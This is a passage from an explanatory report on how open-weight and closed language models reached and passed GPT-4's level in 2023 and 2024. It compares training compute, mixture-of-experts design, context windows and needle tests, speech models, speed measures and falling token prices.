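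| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 19 September | 129.1 | 122.9–130.7 | +2.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | 6 December | 127.4 | 122.7–129.8 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 | +6.9 |

DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B may already have matched GPT-4, whose score of 126.2 lies within both models' intervals. Llama 3.1-405B was the first open-weight model to score higher than GPT-4. It came out in July 2024, two months earlier than implied by Almazrouei and colleagues' estimate of an 18-month lag. Mistral released Mistral Large 2 a day later, largely keeping Mensch's promise of an open model at GPT-4's level during 2024.

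Meta and DeepSeek published detailed accounts of Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, including the model size, training compute and hardware, which OpenAI had kept secret for GPT-4. Meta relied mainly on scale, while DeepSeek reached a higher score with less than a tenth of the compute.

### How Meta built Llama 3.1-405B

Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters to process every token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta chose this design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. The architecture differs little from Llama 2's, and Meta attributed the improvement mainly to better data and more of it.

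Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. About half covered general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% languages other than English. To filter web pages, Meta prompted Llama 2 with its quality requirements, used it to classify a sample of pages, and trained smaller models on the results to classify the rest.

The usual formula, C ≈ 6ND, gives the training compute:

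$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Meta reported the same figure. It is about 1.8 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

Meta chose the model's size by extrapolating from small models, much as OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss. It trained models of many sizes with budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, found the size with the lowest loss for each budget, and fitted a curve for the best number of training tokens:

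$$D^{*}(C) = A\,C^{0.53}$$

Because the exponent is close to one half, extra compute should be split about equally between a larger model and more text. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the optimum on the curve was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta built.

The training run used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each performed about 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 41% of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, the whole computation would take about 67 days without interruption. In one 54-day period, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults, but automatic recovery kept the chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

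### Meta's comparison with closed models

Meta compared the finished model with three closed ones. The version it labeled "GPT-4" was the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, not the original. A selection of the results:

| Test | Llama 3.1-405B | GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (five examples) | 87.3% | 85.1% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, up to ten options) | 73.3% | 64.8% | 74.0% | 77.0% |
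| GPQA | 51.1% | 41.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| MATH | 73.8% | 64.5% | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 88.6% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Nexus (calling other programs) | 58.7% | 50.3% | 56.1% | 45.7% |

Llama was ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on 14 of the 16 tests in the full comparison. Its ten-point lead on GPQA is about two standard errors even if Meta used only the 198 Diamond questions. Llama beat GPT-4o on nine tests and lost on seven. The comparison was fairer than many in this period because Meta tested rival models itself where it could and used the higher of its own result and the published one.

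Meta also estimated how much its models had gained from test material in their training text. The gain was about 14 points on HellaSwag, at most 1.3 on GSM8K and none on MATH. Meta gave no estimate for MMLU, MMLU-Pro or HumanEval, in some cases because short phrases overlapped so often that its method failed.

Human evaluations avoided this problem. Meta collected about 7,000 new prompts, 60% of them hard, and did not show them to the teams developing the model. Annotators compared two answers on a seven-point scale, and an answer counted as a win only if they rated it "better" or "much better", not "slightly better".

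By this measure, Llama and the January GPT-4 Turbo were about equal. Llama did better in long conversations about code and reasoning, and worse in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. On English prompts, it was level with GPT-4o and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it lost to Sonnet in coding and reasoning. Meta ran the evaluation and acknowledged that tone and length strongly influenced the annotators. Still, a tie on unseen prompts is good evidence that Llama's benchmark scores did not come mainly from leaked questions.

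### How DeepSeek-V3 used less compute

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than Llama 3.1-405B, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several techniques that together made it cheap to train and run.

The first is its mixture of experts. Each layer of an ordinary Transformer contains a "feed-forward" network, which holds most of the parameters and processes every token. In all but the first three of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 replaces this network with 257 smaller ones, the experts. One shared expert processes every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token and picks eight. For a token with input x, the layer's output is

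$$y = x + E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{chosen } 8} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where E is an expert's output and the weight g_i is expert i's score divided by the sum of the eight chosen scores.

A router can come to favor a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score that affected only whether the router picked it. After each training step, DeepSeek lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

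DeepSeek-V2 was a mixture-of-experts model that used 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters per token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) calls it the strongest open-weight model of this type at the time of its release. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough, since Google had used the mixture-of-experts approach for machine translation in 2020 and many papers had refined it during 2024.

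DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. As a Transformer generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, each with keys and values of 128 numbers, so a standard design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576, about 57 times fewer. It can reconstruct all the keys and values from 512 of these numbers, and the other 64 encode position. Meta had reduced the same memory by letting groups of 16 heads share keys and values, but across all its layers Llama 3.1-405B still stores about seven times as much per token as DeepSeek-V3.

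Finally, DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range, so one unusually large value can ruin the precision of all the values that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, 8-bit training changed the loss by less than 0.25%.

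DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With its 37 billion active parameters as N, the training compute was:

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The same formula gives a figure for Qwen2.5-72B, which DeepSeek reports trained on 18 trillion tokens:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
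| GPT-4 (original) | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |

Among these four models, the one trained with the least compute scored highest, so training compute was a poor predictor of rank. By the end of 2024, matching GPT-4 no longer required as much compute as GPT-4 had used.

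### What the $5.6 million figure covers

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Pretraining accounted for $5.328 million of that and took just under two months on 2,048 chips. Extending the context window cost $238,000, and post-training cost $10,000.

The figure covers only the chip time for V3's official training run. It excludes salaries and DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs of architectures, algorithms and data. It probably also excludes the work behind an internal version of DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, which produced some of V3's post-training data.

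The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of repeating the final run, not of developing the model, but it can still be compared with the cost of other final runs. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, Llama 3.1-405B's compute comes to about 26 million chip-hours, or $53 million at the same rental price. DeepSeek's final run cost roughly a tenth as much.

### Benchmark scores and practical work

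Open-weight models matched closed ones on older benchmarks sooner than on practical tasks. DeepSeek's own tests show the difference:

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.3% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 49.9% | 65.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.1% | 17.1% | 24.9% | 38.2% | 28.4% |
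| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 23.8% | 24.5% | 42.0% | 38.8% | 50.8% |
| Aider Polyglot (code in several languages) | 7.6% | 5.8% | 49.6% | 16.0% | 45.3% |

All five models scored within about three points of one another on MMLU. Llama 3.1-405B equaled Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that test but fixed only about half as many bugs on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3 made up much of this difference, but it still trailed both closed models on factual questions. DeepSeek attributed this partly to having devoted more of the model's training to Chinese knowledge.

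The table does not include the original GPT-4, so these results do not show that Llama was worse than that model. DeepSeek reported one direct comparison with it, using an automated test called Arena-Hard. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to difficult prompts with those of the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. Llama 3.1-405B scored 69.3%, Qwen2.5-72B 81.2% and DeepSeek-V3 85.5%, where 50% would mean a tie. An automatic judge can favor a particular style, as human voters do, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide. But all three models scored well above 50%, and all three also rank above GPT-4 on the index.

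Of the eight models, DeepSeek-V3 is the most likely to have clearly surpassed the original GPT-4. Its GPQA Diamond score is 20 points above the 39% that GPT-4 scored when the benchmark appeared, a difference of about four standard errors. The two models' intervals on the index overlap by only 1.5 points.

### Hardware and licences

Anyone could download these models, but few people could run the largest ones. Llama 3.1-405B occupies 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the model needs two servers. Meta released software for running it at 8 bits per parameter, which halves the size and lets it fit on one server.

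DeepSeek-V3 needs little computation per token, but it must keep all 671 billion parameters in memory because the router may pick any expert. Even at 8 bits each, they do not fit on one of those servers. To serve many users efficiently, DeepSeek recommended at least 32 chips to read prompts and another 320 to write answers, and acknowledged that this could be a burden for small teams. The 70-billion-parameter models were far more practical. At 8 bits per parameter, Llama 3.3-70B takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits on a single H100, and it scored slightly above the original GPT-4.

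Most people without such hardware had to rent access from a hosting company, which also helped push prices down. But they then had to trust the company to run the model unaltered, and Gao and colleagues' tests showed that this was not always a safe assumption. Organizations that ran their own copy could keep it unchanged indefinitely, which GPT-4's customers could not do.

Licences also restricted how developers could use the models. Meta released Llama 3.1 under its own community licence, which required developers to follow an acceptable-use policy. Epoch AI classifies the November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2 as open for non-commercial use only. Businesses could study that model but needed a separate agreement to build a product on it, so for them Mensch had only partly kept his promise.

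### The lag between open and closed models

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, TIME reported. Epoch measured the lag as the time an open model took to match an earlier closed one. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, took about 16 months to match the original GPT-4.

This method is very sensitive to small differences in score when the leading closed models have similar scores, as they did in 2024. On the index, Qwen2-72B scored just below the original GPT-4, which puts it almost 15 months behind. Llama 3.1-405B came out less than seven weeks later and scored less than four points higher. That was enough to pass GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, so the first closed model to score higher than Llama was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only a month before it. Llama's lag can defensibly be given as 16 months, the time open developers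 took to reach GPT-4's level, or as one month, their distance from the frontier.

A short lag can also coincide with a large gap in capability. DeepSeek-V3 was released three and a half months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first closed model to outscore it, but it scored almost ten index points below the full o1, which OpenAI had released nine days before DeepSeek-V3. In July, Llama 3.1-405B had scored only one point below the leading model.

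The gap looked small in user votes. Stanford's AI Index reported a 1.7% gap on Chatbot Arena, which means the best closed model would win only about 53% of decided votes against the best open-weight one.

Estimates from 2026 still differ on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly longer lag than the three months Epoch AI had reported in October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker on a personal website, uses a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. It gives a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3, the longest on record, and about 2 to 3.5 months for recent models.

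The choice of index explains much of the disagreement. The tracker matches DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus, but V3 scores more than six points higher than Opus on Epoch AI's index. The tracker gives a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed model to outscore GLM-5.2 was Gemini 3 Pro, which was released seven months earlier.

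The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on the eight with private ones. One likely reason is that developers of open models train more heavily towards public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects, though the private benchmarks may measure different skills. The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

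## Competition on context length, images, speech and speed

As scores on general benchmarks converged, companies looked for other ways to make their models stand out. In July 2024, *Smaller, Cheaper, Faster, Sober* (Willison, 2024) relayed the AI writer Drew Breunig's observation that the best models were all converging on GPT-4's level while competing on speed and price. Companies also competed on how much text a model could take at once and whether it could also take images and audio.

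### From 8,000 tokens to two million

The original GPT-4 had a small context window by later standards. Microsoft's *gpt-4-32k* lists a limit of 8,192 tokens for the standard model and 32,768 for a long-context version. The window has to hold everything the model uses to produce an answer, including the earlier conversation and any documents.

| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) | Approximate words |
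|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8,192 or 32,768 | 6,000 or 25,000 |
| Claude | May 2023 | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128,000 | 96,000 |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 128,000, or 1 million in a limited preview | 96,000 or 750,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | June 2024 | 2 million | 1.5 million |

Anthropic moved first, expanding Claude's context window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000. *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Instant the full text of *The Great Gatsby*, about 72,000 tokens, with one line changed to make Mr. Carraway a software engineer. Claude Instant found the change in 22 seconds. Because the novel is famous, the model had probably seen it in training, which would have made the changed line easier to spot than one in an unfamiliar document.

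Claude lost its lead in context length, which Willison called one of its key differentiators, when GPT-4 Turbo came out, and regained it about two weeks later with Claude 2.1. Google then went much further with Gemini 1.5 Pro's million-token window, although at first only selected developers and business customers could use it. Google announced a two-million-token window in May 2024 and opened it to all developers on 27 June, according to *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2* (Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman, 2024).

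### Why long inputs are expensive

In a standard Transformer, a mechanism called attention compares each token with every token before it. An input of n tokens therefore requires about n²/2 comparisons in each attention head. A million tokens is about 122 times as much text as GPT-4's original limit of 8,192 tokens, but requires about 15,000 times as many comparisons.

The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so attention matters little for short inputs and dominates for very long ones. For a token with n others before it, a dense model performs roughly

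$$2N + 4Ldn$$

operations, where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers and d the width of each layer. The first term is the model's ordinary work on the token and the second is attention. In Llama 3.1-405B, which has 126 layers with a width of 16,384, the two terms are equal when n is about 98,000. At a million tokens, attention would take ten times as much arithmetic as everything else.

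Memory also limits context length, because the model stores keys and values for every earlier token. For Llama 3.1-405B at 16 bits per number, these take up about half a megabyte per token. A million tokens would need about 516 gigabytes, which is most of the memory of a server with eight H100 chips, not counting the model itself.

FlashAttention and Ring Attention make long inputs easier to process, though neither removes the quadratic growth in arithmetic. FlashAttention calculates attention in small blocks, so the chip never has to store the full table of comparisons, and Ring Attention divides a long input among many chips. Google did not disclose exactly how it extended Gemini's window, but in *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), a research lead on the project said that an experimental input of 10 million tokens was already close to the thermal limit of Google's chips.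 Google also introduced context caching, which lets developers reuse a long document across several prompts at lower cost.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

A large window is useful only if the model can find what is in it. In November 2023, Gregory Kamradt devised a test of this: hide one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), then ask the model about it. Kamradt's haystack was a collection of essays about start-ups by the investor Paul Graham. The needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

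Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, report results for GPT-4 Turbo at 15 text lengths and 15 needle depths. With long inputs, it began to miss needles placed between 10% and 50% of the way through. Claude 2.1, tested at 35 lengths and 35 depths, became steadily less accurate as the text grew longer.

Anthropic replied that Claude 2.1 could find the needle but tended not to use it. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* explains that Anthropic had trained the model not to answer when a document gave too little support, and the needle, a remark about sandwiches, looked out of place among essays on start-ups. When Anthropic began Claude's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the model's score rose from 27% to 98%.

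Anthropic also asked about a sentence that was originally part of one of the essays. It wrote that Claude answered correctly wherever that essay appeared, but also that the added words improved accuracy on this question to between 90% and 95%. The two statements can't both be exactly right. Still, the jump from 27% to 98% shows that the original score mostly measured the model's willingness to answer rather than its recall. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024), which tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, also found that needle-test results depended on the prompt.

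By February 2024, the needle-in-a-haystack test had become too easy for the best models. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle 99% of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens. But the test only requires a model to find one conspicuous sentence, as a search function would. Someone reading a long contract may need to compare several similar clauses, notice that a later one changes an earlier one, or count how often something occurs.

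### A harder test

Researchers at Nvidia built a test for some of these skills. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, gave 17 models 13 tasks of four kinds:

- Retrieval tasks hide several needles, or surround the right one with similar wrong ones. In the hardest versions, the whole haystack consists of other needles.
- Tracking tasks scatter statements such as "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" through the text and ask for every variable with a given value.
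- Aggregation tasks ask for the most common words in a long list.
- Question-answering tasks hide the paragraphs that contain the answer among unrelated ones.

The researchers generated 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They called a length "effective" for a model if it scored at least as well there as the small Llama 2-7B did at 4,000 tokens, which was 85.6%. A selection of the results:

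| Model | Claimed window | Plain needle test at 128,000 | RULER at 4,000 | RULER at 32,000 | RULER at 128,000 | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 100% | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% | over 128,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 128,000 | 100% | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% | 64,000 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1 million | 100% | 94.7% | 89.9% | 83.1% | 64,000 |
| Yi-34B | 200,000 | 100% | 93.3% | 87.5% | 77.3% | 32,000 |
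| Llama 3.1-70B | 128,000 | 99.6% | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% | 64,000 |

All five models were almost perfect on the plain needle test, but at the same length their RULER scores ranged from 67% to 94%. The GPT-4 Turbo snapshot that got a perfect needle score had missed needles in Kamradt's test. Hsieh and colleagues used a "magic number" as the needle instead of Kamradt's sentence about a sandwich, and they supplied the opening words of the answer. The different results again suggest that details of the prompt matter a great deal.

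As prompts grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo lost 20 points on question answering (79% to 59%), 19 on aggregation and 15 on retrieval, but less than half a point on tracking. One way models can fail on long prompts is by copying from them. When a 128,000-token prompt began with an example of the word-counting task, more than 80% of the output from Yi-34B, an open-weight model, copied that example's answer.

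Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose score stayed above the threshold throughout. This is good evidence that Google led up to 128,000 tokens, but only an eighth of the million-token window it advertised was tested. RULER's tasks are also artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify how well the scores predict performance on real documents.

Long inputs remained a weakness even after windows of this size became common. In 2025, Chroma tested 18 models on tasks of constant difficulty, varying the length of the input, and still found uneven performance as inputs grew. Chroma sells a database for retrieving documents, so it benefits if customers distrust long context windows, but its result agrees with Nvidia's. Anthropic has since promoted "infinite" context for Claude as a way to keep track of large projects over long periods, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic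 expands Claude with “infinite” context windows and multi-agent AI workflows*. But retaining more information does not guarantee that a model uses it well, so in 2026 the advertised window is still a poor guide to how much text a model can handle reliably.

### Images and speech

Developers can enable a language model to process images or sound in two ways. They can chain separate models together, for example by having one describe a picture in writing and another answer questions about the description. The second model then has no access to anything the first leaves out. They can also train one model on several kinds of data, converting pieces of images or sound into the same kind of internal numbers as text tokens.

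GPT-4 could accept images from the start, but in March 2023 OpenAI offered this only as a research preview. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) system card* (2023) accompanied the wider release in September, and developers gained access through the API in November. Google trained Gemini on text, images, audio and video together from the beginning, and Gemini Ultra's results on images were the strongest evidence for Google's claim that it beat GPT-4.

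Gemini 1.5 Pro's long context window also made video practical. Willison reported that the model sampled one frame per second and used 258 tokens for each. An hour of video therefore takes about 930,000 tokens, which just fits in the million-token window. Claude 2.1's 200,000 tokens would hold less than 13 minutes at the same rate. Sampling one frame per second would miss many events that last less than a second. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis described giving Gemini a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film and a simple line drawing, from which it identified the matching scene.

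OpenAI's speech feature originally used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's words, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third converted it to speech. The text model received no information about tone of voice, background noise or who was speaking, and the system could not produce laughter or singing. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, replaced all three models with a single neural network trained on text, images and audio.

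| Voice system | Average response time |
|---|---|
| Chain with GPT-3.5 | 2.8 seconds |
| Chain with GPT-4 | 5.4 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 seconds (0.23 at best) |

These figures come from OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), which compares the new response time with a person's in conversation. GPT-4o responded about 17 times faster than the chain with GPT-4, but that gain may not all have come from combining the models. If the transcription and speech stages took equally long in both chains, GPT-4 alone accounted for at least 2.6 of the 5.4 seconds, so a faster text model would also have shortened the delay. Using tone and background sound, however, required a model that could process audio directly.

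At launch, GPT-4o accepted only text and images and answered only in text. Developers did not get access to its speech-to-speech abilities until October 2024, when OpenAI released the Realtime API (*Introducing the Realtime API*, 2024).

Fast speech has remained difficult to combine with careful reasoning. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, OpenAI's later GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.12 seconds to produce audio at its lowest reasoning setting and scores 71.8% on a test of spoken reasoning questions. At a high setting, it takes 2.33 seconds and scores 96.6%.

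### Two measures of speed

For written answers, the delay has two parts. "Time to first token" is how long a user waits before any text appears, and "tokens per second" is how fast the rest follows. An answer of n tokens takes about

$$T = t_{\text{first}} + \frac{n-1}{r}$$

seconds, where r is the number of tokens per second. With a half-second wait, a 400-token answer would take about 20 seconds at 20 tokens per second and 10 seconds at 40. A short answer depends mainly on the first term, which grows with the length of the prompt because the model must process all of it before writing anything.

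OpenAI described GPT-4o as twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo and half the price, but did not publish the underlying measurements. Artificial Analysis later measured GPT-4o's median time to first token at 0.91 seconds for a 10,000-token prompt, according to SignalWire, which sells voice software. That is almost three times OpenAI's average for spoken replies, which may not have involved prompts of that length.

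The hardware and the number of other users affect speed as much as the model does. SignalWire reports 0.15 seconds for Llama 3.3-70B on four H100 chips serving one request at a time. In a test with many simultaneous requests, the similarly sized Llama 2-70B had a median of 0.44 seconds, and the slowest one in a thousand requests took more than two seconds. Speeds reported without the prompt length and server load are therefore weak evidence of which company has the faster model.

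Tokens per second can also mislead because models divide text differently. GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, needed 33 tokens for a sample Gujarati sentence that had previously taken 145. A model generating tokens at the same rate would therefore write that sentence 4.4 times as fast, and a context window of the same size would hold more Gujarati text. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 2.9 for Hindi but only 1.1 for English, so English speakers would have noticed little of this improvement.

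### Whether general benchmarks missed real progress

Most general benchmarks of the period used short written questions, so they could hardly measure these gains. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores no higher than the original GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although it could accept almost 16 times as much text as the standard GPT-4. OpenAI said GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and claimed records mainly in other languages, vision and audio.

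Some of the new abilities made new tasks possible. Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and reported that the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person using the same material. A model with an 8,000-token window could not have read the grammar in one prompt. Recognizing a speaker's tone is also a different ability from answering questions about a transcript.

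However, Synthedia's *Anthropic's Claude 2.1 LLM Has a 200K Context Window* argued that windows of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens should cover most uses. Developers could also work around a small window by searching a document and giving the model only the relevant passages. OpenAI introduced a tool for this on the same day as GPT-4 Turbo. But Anthropic's *100K Context Windows* had argued that giving the model the whole text was likely to work better for complex questions that draw on many parts of it.

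Handling long inputs is also partly separate from general ability. GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only 9 billion parameters, beat GPT-4 Turbo by about two points on RULER at 128,000 tokens, more than sampling error would explain, but trailed it by two points at 4,000 tokens. Its lead at the longest length is weak evidence that it could solve harder problems than GPT-4 Turbo.

Long context and direct audio processing were therefore gains in capability that general benchmarks largely missed, while speed mostly made existing abilities more useful. None of these improvements implied better reasoning about short, difficult questions. Someone who judged progress by such questions could reasonably see little change in early 2024, even though models had become much better at searching long reports and holding spoken conversations.

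## How GPT-4-level capability became smaller and cheaper

While companies competed on context length and speech, the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by more than 99%. In March 2023, OpenAI charged about $36 per million tokens for GPT-4. Sixteen months later, it charged 24 cents per million tokens for GPT-4o mini, a far smaller model with almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

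### OpenAI's prices in 2023 and 2024

Providers charge separately for input tokens (the prompt) and output tokens (the answer), and output costs more. A blended price combines the two. The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024), in *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, assumed that input makes up 80% of the tokens:

$$P = 0.8\,P_{\text{in}} + 0.2\,P_{\text{out}}$$

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch announcement, the model cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, or $30 and $60 per million. The blended price was therefore 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = $36. The same calculation for later models gives:

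| Model | Date | Input | Output | Blended price | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $36 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 | $14 | 126.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.24 | 126.9 |
| GPT-4o (new version) | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | $4 | 129.1 |

The August price comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). The blended price of OpenAI's main model thus fell from $36 to $4 in 17 months. Ng found the yearly fall, p, by solving

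$$(1-p)^{17/12} = \frac{4}{36}$$

which gives about 79%. Customers who could wait up to 24 hours for an answer paid only $2, a fall of 87% a year. The result depends on the mix of tokens, because input became 12 times cheaper and output only six times. A customer who wrote short prompts and wanted long answers saved less than the blend suggests.

The original GPT-4 still cost $60 per million output tokens in December 2024, so customers saved money only by moving to a newer model. Ng thought that having to check whether an application still behaved properly after such a move was a major barrier to switching.

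GPT-4o mini brought a much larger price drop. Its blended price was 1/150 of GPT-4's, equivalent to a 43-fold fall each year. Ng imagined an application that continuously uses 100 tokens per second. It would have cost about $13 an hour with the original GPT-4, $1.44 with the August version of GPT-4o and 9 cents with GPT-4o mini.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o mini's 90% interval runs from 121.0 to 128.7 and lies inside GPT-4's. However, the small model was better at mathematics and code, and probably worse at the broad factual knowledge that MMLU tests. It scored 82.0% on MMLU, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* (2024), four points below GPT-4. On HumanEval it scored 87.2%, 20 points above GPT-4's score before post-training. On the hardest MATH problems, Epoch AI lists 48% for GPT-4o mini and 23% for GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot. The tie on the index is also less certain than it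 looks, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges patchier test coverage for small models.

### Inferring a model's size from its price and speed

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o mini's parameter count, but it told TechCrunch that the model was roughly the size of Llama 3-8B, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to *Mini but Mighty*. If GPT-4o mini has about 8 billion parameters, it is more than 200 times smaller than GPT-4, which reportedly has 1.8 trillion. This ratio is only a rough estimate, because Llama 3-8B is the only one of the three comparison models whose size is public.

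Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated the sizes of two larger closed models in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), starting from the economics of running them. To generate each token, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, so a smaller model can generate tokens faster. The provider can fetch the parameters once for a batch of requests from many customers. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down every customer's answer. A model of a given size therefore has a curve of possible speeds and costs, and faster service costs more.

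Erdil calculated this curve for GPT-4 and for scaled-down versions of it, assuming that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 per hour. He then compared the curves with what the companies offered:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion (reported) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | no estimate |
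| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion |

Erdil estimated that OpenAI would need a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size to serve GPT-4o comfortably at more than 100 tokens per second, but warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. Erdil's estimate of Sonnet's size is more of a guess. A very efficient provider might just break even serving the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs, which implies a smaller model.

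Models at GPT-4's level clearly became smaller. Llama 3.3-70B and Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, both score above GPT-4 on the index, and their parameter counts can be checked because their weights are public. The estimates for closed models are weaker because price and speed depend mainly on active parameters, and Erdil's curves describe scaled-down versions of GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts released thirteen days after his article, had over three times as many parameters as his estimate for GPT-4o and sold for about a ninth of GPT-4o's price. If OpenAI used a similarly sparse design, GPT-4o could have far more than 200 billion parameters in total.

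### Why models stopped growing, and whether growth resumed

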